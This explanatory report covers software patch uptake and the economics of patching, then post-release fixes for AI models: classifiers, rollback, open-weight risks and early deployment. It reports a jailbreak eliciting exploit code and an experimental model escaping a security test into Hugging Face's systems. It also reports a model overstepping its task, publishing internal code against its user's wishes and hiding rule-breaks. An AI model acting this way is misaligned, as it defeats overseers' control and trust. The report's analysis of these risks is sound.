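Log4j was harder to patch because it is a component inside thousands of other products. A company often had to find out which of its programs contained it, then wait for each program's maker to release an update. The first patch was also incomplete, and more followed within weeks. The US Cyber Safety Review Board warned in 2022 that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer. When the security company Veracode examined about 38,000 applications in late 2023, 2.8% still had a version with the original flaw. (The more widely reported figure of 38% included versions with other flaws.)

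More recent data suggest that many organisations never finish patching. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls, which connect a company's network to the internet. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

The 32-day figure is a poor measure of total exposure because it covers only the 54% of flaws that organisations fully fixed. If we treat it as an average and assume that the other 46% stayed vulnerable all year, the average exposure is about 185 days per flaw. The flaws that were never fully fixed account for 91% of that exposure, so halving the time to patch the others would reduce the total by only about 5%.

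### Why users wait

Installing a patch often means restarting a machine, which may be difficult for a hospital or an airline. A patch can also break something, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did, so many companies test patches on a few machines first. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie et al., 2002) compared the risk of a bad patch with the risk of an attack. It found that the best times to install were 10 and 30 days after release, when makers had withdrawn or corrected many of the bad patches.

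Waiting that long has since become more dangerous. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Somebody who followed the 2002 advice could now install most patches after attacks have begun.

Users also ignore the risk their machines create for others. August and Tunca (2006) study this problem in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, where an unpatched machine can infect other unpatched machines. As a much simpler example, suppose installing a patch costs each user $50 in lost time and an infection costs $1,000. If nobody patches, every machine has a 20% chance of infection, and this chance falls in proportion to the share of users who patch.

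Once only a quarter of machines are unpatched, each of those has a 5% chance of infection. The expected loss is $50, which is no more than the cost of patching, so the remaining users have no reason to patch. But the total cost would be lowest with only an eighth unpatched, because each unpatched machine also endangers the others. Paying users $25 to install the patch would reduce the unpatched share to an eighth.

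August and Tunca compare leaving users alone, forcing them to patch, paying them to patch and taxing use of the software. For software that a company sells, paying users to patch works best when patching is expensive and the security risk is high, and it can also raise the vendor's profit. Otherwise, leaving users alone is best. For free software, a tax on use is usually best. Forced patching is never the best policy, probably because it drives away people who would get some value from the software but not enough to justify patching it.

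### How a patch helps attackers

A patch changes the faulty code, so an attacker can find the fault by comparing the old and new versions. Brumley and colleagues (2008) automated much of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. They generated attacks on five Microsoft programs within minutes, using only the patches.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured attacks using honeypots, decoy computers set up to record attempted break-ins. They found that releasing a patch for a flaw the public didn't know about caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks at first, but they increased again over time.

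Such a spike can cancel the benefit of a patch in the short run. In the example with 1,000 machines, the patch reduced exposure from 31,000 machine-days to 16,000. But if its publication more than doubled the rate of attacks, users would suffer more harm that month than with no patch. Withholding the patch would still be a poor policy, since patched machines stay safe after the month ends and attackers can find flaws without help.

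Attackers often find flaws before they are publicly disclosed. The security company VulnCheck reported that 32% of the flaws newly identified as exploited in the first half of 2025 had been attacked by the day of their disclosure. Most published flaws are never known to be attacked, so this figure applies only to the minority that are.

Defenders can use AI to search old code for flaws and test repairs, and attackers can use it to study patches and write attacks. AI probably shortens the time needed to find a flaw, write a patch or develop an attack much more than it shortens the time a hospital needs to restart its servers. If so, faster patching by makers may not help users who take weeks to install the patches.

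### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two flaws known as PHP2Shell affected PHP, which runs about 70% of websites. In the more serious one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave half-built data that PHP later treated as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how one of PHP's developers noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody could find a practical way to exploit it. The patch was hard to design, even though copying a finished one costs almost nothing. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash a server or requiring changes to many extensions by other programmers. The team made decisions by consensus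 and couldn't agree, so work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames it on the decision process and a lack of resources.

On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) credits AI with helping the firm's researchers develop it. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it later in August. A flaw that looked theoretical to human experts in 2024 had become an emergency. Three groups found it within two weeks, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found it too.

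The patches came 71 days after Calif's report. The PHP team used AI to help check reports and group duplicates, but people made every decision and worked on every patch. They also had to deal with more than 100 reports since July that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

The developers planned to get the patches to the largest web hosts before publishing them. That plan began to fail on October 20, when the flaws' identifiers started circulating online at about 15:00 UTC. In *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), the team told users to prepare for a release at 14:00 the next day and reserved the right to publish sooner if details leaked or attacks began. The patches came out on October 21, a day earlier than originally planned.

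At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws before the patch was released. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Amazon's finding that somebody tried to exploit them on one of its honeypots on October 17. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned about them. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, reports a suspicious request to the company's own decoys about 16 hours before the patch, roughly seven hours after the identifiers began to circulate.

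Many operators, including government agencies and media organisations, took their websites offline until they could patch them. This kept attackers out but also made the sites unavailable to everyone else. The harm from a flaw therefore includes the disruption caused by precautions, even if nobody exploits the flaw. The web host DreamHost applied the patches across its whole network, so its customers had less to do.

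Attempts to exploit the flaws soon became common. By the morning of October 26, a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attackers had taken control of a researcher's honeypots 35 times, but the researcher had set them up to make the attack easier. There was no sign of widespread success against real servers, and one security company withdrew its statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

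Attackers appear to have compromised some real servers. Tsai also quotes a report from Dream Research that an apparently Chinese campaign, assisted by AI, took complete control of 25 servers, including some in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw in the operating system.

That is very little damage for flaws in such widely used software. Whittaker attributes this to large hosts receiving patches early and to the flaws being difficult to exploit. The shutdowns may also have helped, and nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known victims is weak evidence that it did, because the precautions may have helped keep that number low. The security firm Trail of Bits also has an unreleased attack that its chief executive says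 works on ordinary server configurations.

PHP's developers left a third, less dangerous flaw out of the October release, to be fixed in a routine update. In November they released patches for seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Operators who had rushed to install the October patches had to patch again.

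Others run PHP 8.1 or older, which receive no official patch according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, although unofficial fixes exist for some of these versions. PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office equipment. Sanabria, a security commentator, considers these low risk unless they are exposed to untrusted networks, but many owners probably don't know the devices run PHP. On October 30, Whittaker reported that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

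### Disclosure deadlines and competition

Users can't install a patch until the vendor releases it, so security researchers have long looked for ways to make vendors work faster, such as threatening to publish flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that, on any given day, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

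Publishing a vulnerability immediately would leave users defenceless while the vendor wrote the patch. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a compromise in which the vendor has a deadline before disclosure. A vendor doesn't bear all of its customers' losses, so it patches later than would be best for society, and a deadline can push it to patch sooner.

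Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they release a patch in time, it usually waits until 30 days after the release, so that users can install the patch. The vendors it dealt with took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The deadline may have helped, but other things changed in those years too.

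Pressure can also come from other vendors. When several have the same flaw in their products, the first to publish a patch may reveal the flaw to attackers, so the rest have to hurry. That could explain why Arora, Forman and colleagues found that vendors affect each other's patching times even when they sell in different markets.

Reminders can get users to install patches faster, at least a little. Weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable, and those operators patched at a rate 47% higher than a group the researchers hadn't yet contacted.

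### How far automatic updates close the gap

Automatic updates get patches installed much faster than reminders do. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) compared web browsers and found that 97% of users of Google's Chrome, which updated itself without asking, had the latest version within 21 days of its release. Firefox, which asked users before restarting, reached 85%, Safari 53% and Opera 24%. One of the researchers worked at Google, and the browsers had different kinds of users, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the difference of 73 percentage points between Chrome and Opera.

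Automatic updates also reduce the problem in August and Tunca's model. If installing a patch takes no effort, users have little reason to leave their machines unprotected, even if they don't care about other people's machines.

Nappa and colleagues (2015) followed 1,593 flaws on 8.4 million computers in *The Attack of the Clones*. Patches reached users sooner in programs with automatic updates, but for the typical flaw across the ten programs, at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch when an attack became available. Some computers also had the same faulty code in two programs, only one of which had been patched. Patches for such shared flaws came out up to 118 days apart.

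Companies often turn off automatic updates on important servers because they fear a bad patch. This fear is reasonable, since an update that reaches every machine within an hour can break them all in that time. A maker can limit the damage by updating a few machines first, but the last group then stays exposed to the original flaw for longer, and even a few days may be too long if attackers are already exploiting it.

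### What a maker should assume about uptake

A maker that stops counting harm on the day it publishes a patch can badly underestimate the value of testing. If each exposed machine in the 1,000-machine example suffers $1 of harm a day, a fault does $1,000 of harm before the patch and $16,000 in total. These figures can be used in the testing-time model, with 100 faults at the start, a cost of $2,000 per fix, and testing that costs $50,000 a week and finds faults at the same rate as before.

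| Harm the maker counts | Weeks of testing | Faults left | Total cost, including all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patch is published | 0 | 100 | $1.80m |
| Until every machine has the patch | 12.8 | 27.8 | $1.14m |

The first maker counts the harm its users suffer until the patch exists, but it assumes they are safe from then on, so it does no testing.

Installing patches also takes users' time. If that time is worth $5 per installation, each fault adds another $5,000 in costs, and the best plan is to test for 15.3 weeks and leave 21.7 faults. Makers can reduce this cost by putting several fixes into one patch, but users then remain exposed to the first fault while the maker collects the other fixes.

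A maker should estimate uptake from records of its own earlier patches, if it has them, and look at the whole curve instead of the median, because the machines that take a year to be patched matter more than those that take a week. It should also assume that attacks on a serious flaw may begin by the day the patch is released, and that publishing the patch may increase them. Faults that no attacker can exploit, such as a misplaced button, don't need this extra caution.

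The right assumption about patch uptake differs across versions of the same product. A maker that hosts its software can expect nearly complete uptake within hours, and one that sells a self-updating browser might reasonably plan for 97% in three weeks. If the same code also goes into a router that its owner will never update, the maker should test that code as if patching were impossible.

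## What can be fixed in an AI model after release

The provider of a hosted AI model doesn't have to wait for users to install a fix. The fix itself is usually the weak point, because it tends to make a bad behaviour rarer without removing it.

### Why models are harder to repair than programs

A programmer who traces a fault to particular lines of code can remove it by rewriting them, although the correction isn't always right, as PHP's second round of patches showed. A language model's tendency to flatter people comes from its parameters rather than from a particular line of code. Those parameters also affect other things the model does, so developers change its behavior mainly by training it on examples of what they want.

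Training makes some responses more likely and others less so. Suppose people have a billion conversations a week with a chatbot, and it encourages a dangerous plan in one of every 10,000. If retraining cuts that rate to one in a million, which would be a very good fix, the chatbot will still encourage a dangerous plan in 1,000 conversations a week, down from 100,000.

Knowledge is particularly hard to remove once a model has learned it, and developers have found it difficult even to change much, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Most fixes therefore try to stop the model from using what it knows in harmful ways.

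### Fixes for a hosted model

| Fix | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Little to write, but the model has to process the extra text with every request | The behaviour returns when the model doesn't follow the instruction |
| Added safety classifier | Training, computing for every request, and some harmless requests blocked | The model keeps the ability, and some harmful requests get through |
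| Retraining | Computing, staff time and another round of testing | The behaviour becomes rarer, and new faults may appear |
| Rollback | Whatever had improved since the earlier version | Any fault that the earlier version also had |
| Withdrawal | Everything users were getting from the model | Harm that has already happened |

Changed instructions and classifiers use computing power every time anyone uses the model, unlike a finished software patch. Each instruction uses little computing power, but instructions accumulate. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on data from more than 1,000 customers of the company, which sells monitoring tools. System prompts made up 69% of the text that these customers' applications sent to models.

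Classifiers also miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting that catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 3% would stop about one more harmful request per million, but it would also block another 20,000 harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the one extra request might help someone attack a power grid, but not if it would only produce a rude poem.

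Rollback worked fairly well for GPT-4o because the flattery had come with the latest update. Rollback would not fix a jailbreak that also works on the previous version. A retrained model needs testing again because further training can make a model worse, as it did with GPT-4o.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a provider has done that testing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. Most published detailed safety results, but none let outsiders confirm that they were using the model those results described. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model. A provider can also change a system prompt or a classifier without changing the model. Abraham and Bucknall could see only what the companies disclosed, so they don't know how often unannounced changes happen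 or how many make a model worse.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that Amazon, although it is Anthropic's largest outside investor, took its findings to the US Commerce Department instead of to Anthropic.

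The government's order of June 12 covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a request about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Over about the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still respond in a very small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

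Members of the public could use the bypass for a little over three days. They could have used it for about three weeks if Anthropic had left the model running until the new classifier was ready. Withdrawing the model therefore prevented most of the possible exposure, but it took the model away from everyone for almost 19 days. Anthropic says the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. Without notice, businesses in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost systems they had built into their daily work.

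Some of the over-blocking was easy to fix later. On August 7 Anthropic retuned a separate set of safeguards, for biology, which had been switching users to a weaker model when they asked about things like lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A developer that can easily adjust its classifiers has a good reason to start with strict ones and loosen them, since wrongly blocking a question usually wastes only a little of someone's time and a wrong decision to answer could do permanent damage.

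### How serious the bypass was

The benefit of the suspension depends on how much harm the bypass would have done each day, and Anthropic maintains that it would have done almost none. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that's right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

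Anthropic attributes the result to how it sets its classifiers. They block harmful requests and also a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. By this account, the Amazon researchers had unlocked some routine defensive work that Fable 5 was blocking as a precaution.

Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1 and had a strong incentive to play the problem down. The order didn't explain the security concern in detail. But the government may have had other motives. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the company and the administration had been in dispute for months, and that a federal judge had found an earlier measure against Anthropic seemed designed to punish it.

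The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence on either side, because government researchers who had the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's general position, but safeguards that are strong overall can still have a dangerous gap.

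Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, with help from Amazon and other companies. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. One that led a model to discover the Log4j flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but today it would get the lowest rating because every security scanner already detects that flaw.

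This makes sense for judging a single jailbreak, but if several companies' models give the same dangerous help, each company can truthfully rate its own model's contribution as small.

### Customers who stay on old versions

Hosting a model removes the delay in installing a fix only for people who use the current version. Companies that have built an application on a model often prefer to keep the same version, because a new one may respond differently to the same prompts. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study label their versions, and five document how customers can stay on a particular one.

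Many customers keep using older models. Datadog found that 22% of the organisations in its data were still using GPT-4o in March 2026, almost two years after its release, although OpenAI had by then removed it from ChatGPT. Another 19% used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which had a newer replacement. A survey by the venture capital firm a16z suggests that Anthropic's customers, at least, switch faster. It found that 75% of them were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, far more than used its older models.

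An old model may be less dangerous than an unpatched program, because even if it is worse at refusing harmful requests, it may also be less capable of carrying them out. A provider can also put a new classifier in front of an old model, so that fix can reach every customer. Retraining produces a new version, so it can't help customers who stay on the old one. Changing the chatbot's instructions can't help them either, because companies that build their own applications usually write their own instructions.

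The provider can eventually switch off the old version, which ends the exposure but breaks any application that still depends on it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied thousands of changes to publicly shared code that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median move was 39 days late. Some applications failed without anyone noticing, including one that identified breeds and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

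Only 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs to something in use, so a late change didn't always mean that something had broken. The study also leaves out projects that never moved, and including them would make the results worse.

Longer notice seems to help. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of moves were late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice that it was closing an older interface. Part of that difference may be because leaving the interface meant rewriting code, not just changing a model's name, which gave developers more reason to plan. But a year's notice also means running the old model for another year. A provider that finds a serious fault in it has to choose between leaving some people exposed and breaking other people's applications.

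Only 8% of the applications in Kim's data moved to a different company's model, so the provider loses little either way, and most of the harm from a sudden retirement falls on customers.

Individual users can also lose something when a model is replaced. Some were attached enough to GPT-4o to campaign to keep it, under the name Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) suggests that people develop habits and expectations around a particular model that may not carry over to its replacement, even if it can do the same tasks. Some of the warmth these users missed may have been close to the flattery that OpenAI had tried to remove.

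### Copies that nobody can recall

A provider can switch off an old hosted model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, and any fault in those copies can do harm for as long as people keep using them.

Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, worries that by 2035 anyone will be able to jailbreak the models of 2026, and that some of the information those models can provide, especially about biology, will still be as dangerous as it is now. Anthropic can withdraw a hosted model like Fable 5.2 long before then, so the problem is mainly with open-weight models of similar ability, which Mcmurchie expects within a year.

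How much harm an old copy can do depends on whether the danger fades. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less of a threat as defenders find and patch the same flaws. If the harm it does halves every year, the total over ten years is about 1.4 times a year's harm at the starting rate. If the harm stays constant, as it might for knowledge about a disease, the total is 10 times a year's harm at that rate, or about seven times as much.

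Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but users can undo this with further training. Users can also turn off a separate filter. Casper and colleagues report that people have shared thousands of language models retrained to disable their safeguards. They conclude that, with enough effort, someone can undo the safeguards on any open model, so the realistic aim is to increase the effort required.

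One promising idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Some experiments that removed whole areas of science produced models that were harder to retrain for harm. But OpenAI's attempt with its open-weight models didn't work well, and *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on one of the successes. The researchers gave a model trained on all the dangerous material the same apparent resistance, at little expense, by changing how its parameters were set up. The missing knowledge may therefore have contributed little or nothing to the resistance. Filtering could still help against the people, probably the great majority, who don't try to retrain the model.

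Some open models have few safeguards to remove. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, while Fable 5 was offline. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI called the model's safeguards mixed and found that they let it help develop attacks on software.

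The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2, an open model, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even a perfect repair to a hosted model may therefore keep the public from getting a hacking ability for only about half a year, though defenders can use that time to find and patch security flaws.

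Z.ai specifically trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to get better at finding flaws in software. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower on a test of turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was setting up a programme to give access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Such limits stop working once the weights are public. In September Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai for customers, published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

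### The case for releasing weights

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, and a business can run one on its own computers and adapt it to its own work. Another attraction is that nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so the business can keep using the model after its developer retires it. The applications in Kim's study would have kept working if they had used downloaded models.

Openness also helps safety research. Outside researchers can study an open model directly, as several groups did with DeepSeek's R1, and may find faults that its developer missed. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from gaining too much power (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an MIT Technology Review article).

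Strict safeguards on hosted models can also hinder defenders. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers wouldn't keep comparable models from attackers once others had released them.

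Stoica's argument is strong for a model that adds little to what people can already download, but much weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because releasing that model makes the ability available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which supports open release, acknowledges that safeguards built into open models are still at an early stage and need much more work.

### Harms that a fix can and can't undo

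| Harm | What a fix can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer | Make similar answers rarer | Anything a user has already done because of it |
| Leaked data | Stop further leaks | Copies that other people have made |
| A completed intrusion | Block the method and the account behind it | Theft, damage and the cost of cleaning up |
| Dangerous knowledge already obtained | Keep it from the next person who asks | What the first person has learned |
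| A model copied or acting outside its developer's control | Protect the versions that the developer still runs | Anything the other copy does |

Most bad answers belong in the first row and do little damage. If a model gets a recipe wrong, the error spoils a dinner, and a fix the next day is soon enough. The same type of fault can be far more serious in an answer about how much medicine to take.

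A data leak can be fixed only if people can replace what they lost. They can change a password but not their medical history. Even when a replacement is possible, people may not make it; after Heartbleed, most website operators failed to replace their encryption certificates.

An intrusion may be over before anyone notices it. OpenAI could stop its model once it knew what had happened, but Hugging Face still had to work out what the intruder had done. The model was still in testing, so there was no release to roll back.

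A fast fix can prevent harm even after a model has given someone dangerous information, because one answer is rarely enough on its own. Someone who needs the model's help with ten steps and loses access after the third may never finish, unless they can get the rest from an open-weight model.

If somebody steals a hosted model's weights, the developer is in much the same position as if it had released them openly, except that it never tested the model for open release. An AI agent running outside its developer's control is harder to deal with, since new instructions or a classifier on the developer's computers may never reach it. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent is allowed to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A developer has to set those limits before the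 agent starts work.

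## The case for learning from early release

Before release, a developer can guard only against problems it has thought of. Supporters of early release argue that people will always use an AI system in ways no tester expected, so it's better to discover those uses while the system is too weak to do much damage.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI has made this case since at least 2023. It comes down to four claims:

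1. Real use reveals faults that testers don't imagine.
2. Society adapts better to AI in steps than all at once.
3. What developers learn from one system helps them make the next one safer.
4. Mistakes cost less while systems are weak.

In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that there is a limit to what it can learn in a lab, because even after extensive testing it couldn't predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from the same year, argues that a gradual transition to AGI (AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) would give governments time to write rules and let people work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI wanted to release weaker systems first to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

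By 2025 OpenAI had also explained how its thinking had changed. It used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, in which case weaker systems would be useful mainly for practising extreme caution. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers can use each system to learn about the next.

On this view, a developer that delays release only postpones surprises until its system is more powerful. Delay also has no option value for faults that appear only in use, because the developer can't learn about them by waiting.

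OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between training and public release, and it did not present early release as a replacement for testing.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses. The chance of seeing this at least once in 100,000 tests is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. With 100 million uses a day, it happens about 100 times a day, and the first case comes after about 14 minutes on average. Release finds the fault at once, and 100 people a day meet it.

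Developers would need to run about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault before release. That is feasible if AI models simulate the users. But simulated users may not do the odd things that real users do, and a person or a program still has to recognise the dangerous answer among three million others.

The developer also has to notice the fault after release. Suppose the fault affects one use in a million, one affected user in 100 reports it, and the developer investigates after three reports. About 300 people will have encountered the fault by then, however large the release. This takes three days with 100 million daily uses and 300 days with one million. If the fix then takes another three days, the larger release exposes 300 more people and the smaller one exposes three more. The larger release finds the fault 100 times sooner but harms only about twice as many people.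 That is worthwhile if the fault is minor, but if it is serious, harming 300 people before the developer investigates is already unacceptable.

Developers should find common faults before release. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses would appear about 100 times in 100,000 tests, but if it were left in the product, it would reach 100,000 people on the first day after release.

Good testers also look for faults instead of imitating ordinary users. If they know roughly where to look, they might make the one-in-a-million fault 100 times more likely to appear, and 100,000 tests would then show it about ten times. Release therefore adds most for rare faults that nobody thought to look for, and it doesn't justify dropping tests that would have found the others.

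### What use has revealed

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, starting with GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, misuse often differed from what the company had feared most, and experience exposed gaps in the existing tests. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Long conversations tended to trigger this behavior, and Microsoft soon limited their length.

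The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension is a more complicated case. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a public contest in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any forbidden request. According to Anthropic, the bypass that Amazon found within days was narrow, so it didn't contradict the contest's result. But the contest hadn't ruled out a weakness that would worry a government. Large-scale use also brings far more attempts to get past the safeguards. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour trying, that would total 10,000 hours.

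The most detailed record is of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Anthropic worried that an early version might damage the company's systems, so it withheld the model from staff for 24 hours while several teams checked. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it also shut down similar evaluations that other people were running. In another, it put internal code on a public web page against the user's wishes.

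Early versions also tried to hide that they had broken a rule, though Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. The company says it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and the problems occurred in those sessions.

This is good evidence that use reveals problems that testing misses, but it's weaker evidence for *public* release, because Anthropic found these problems without one. It must have monitored well over a million sessions to find several cover-ups at that rate. A large developer can apparently find even very rare faults by monitoring its own staff's use of a model, though staff won't use it in all the ways that teenagers or criminals do.

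All these cases also come from a biased sample, because a fault that escapes testing can become news, while one that testers catch usually gets only a line in a long technical document. The cases show that testing misses important faults, but they can't be used to estimate what share it misses.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for early release has a precedent in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and that by the time they are clear, the technology is often too deeply embedded to control. *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma & technological determinism* (2018) quotes the central line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that change becomes hard because people and institutions adjust their behaviour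 around the technology, and those who benefit from it resist controls.

Releasing hosted models early seems to offer a way out of the Collingridge dilemma, because people's use of a model reveals its effects while the provider can still change it overnight. Collingridge himself advised favoring technologies that remain easy to correct.

But a provider that can change a model may still find it very hard to do so. Businesses already depended on Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it after three days, and some people campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Developers learn from every release, but people also come to depend on the model, so early release helps only if developers learn what needs changing before too many people rely on it as it is.

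Some effects of a release are also outside the provider's control from the start. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a huge increase in the use of language models and in spending on them. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off at any time in 2023, but Google and others would have kept building rivals.

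### Small steps and time to learn

In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, the Oxford researcher who worked on several of the AI competition models described earlier, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. A new AI system can differ greatly from the last one, and Trager wasn't convinced by OpenAI's suggestion that the steps would be small. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, among the releases that felt like jumps, and expects the most important ones to come later. A jump could make existing safety methods fail just as failure becomes more dangerous.

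OpenAI partly accepts this. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

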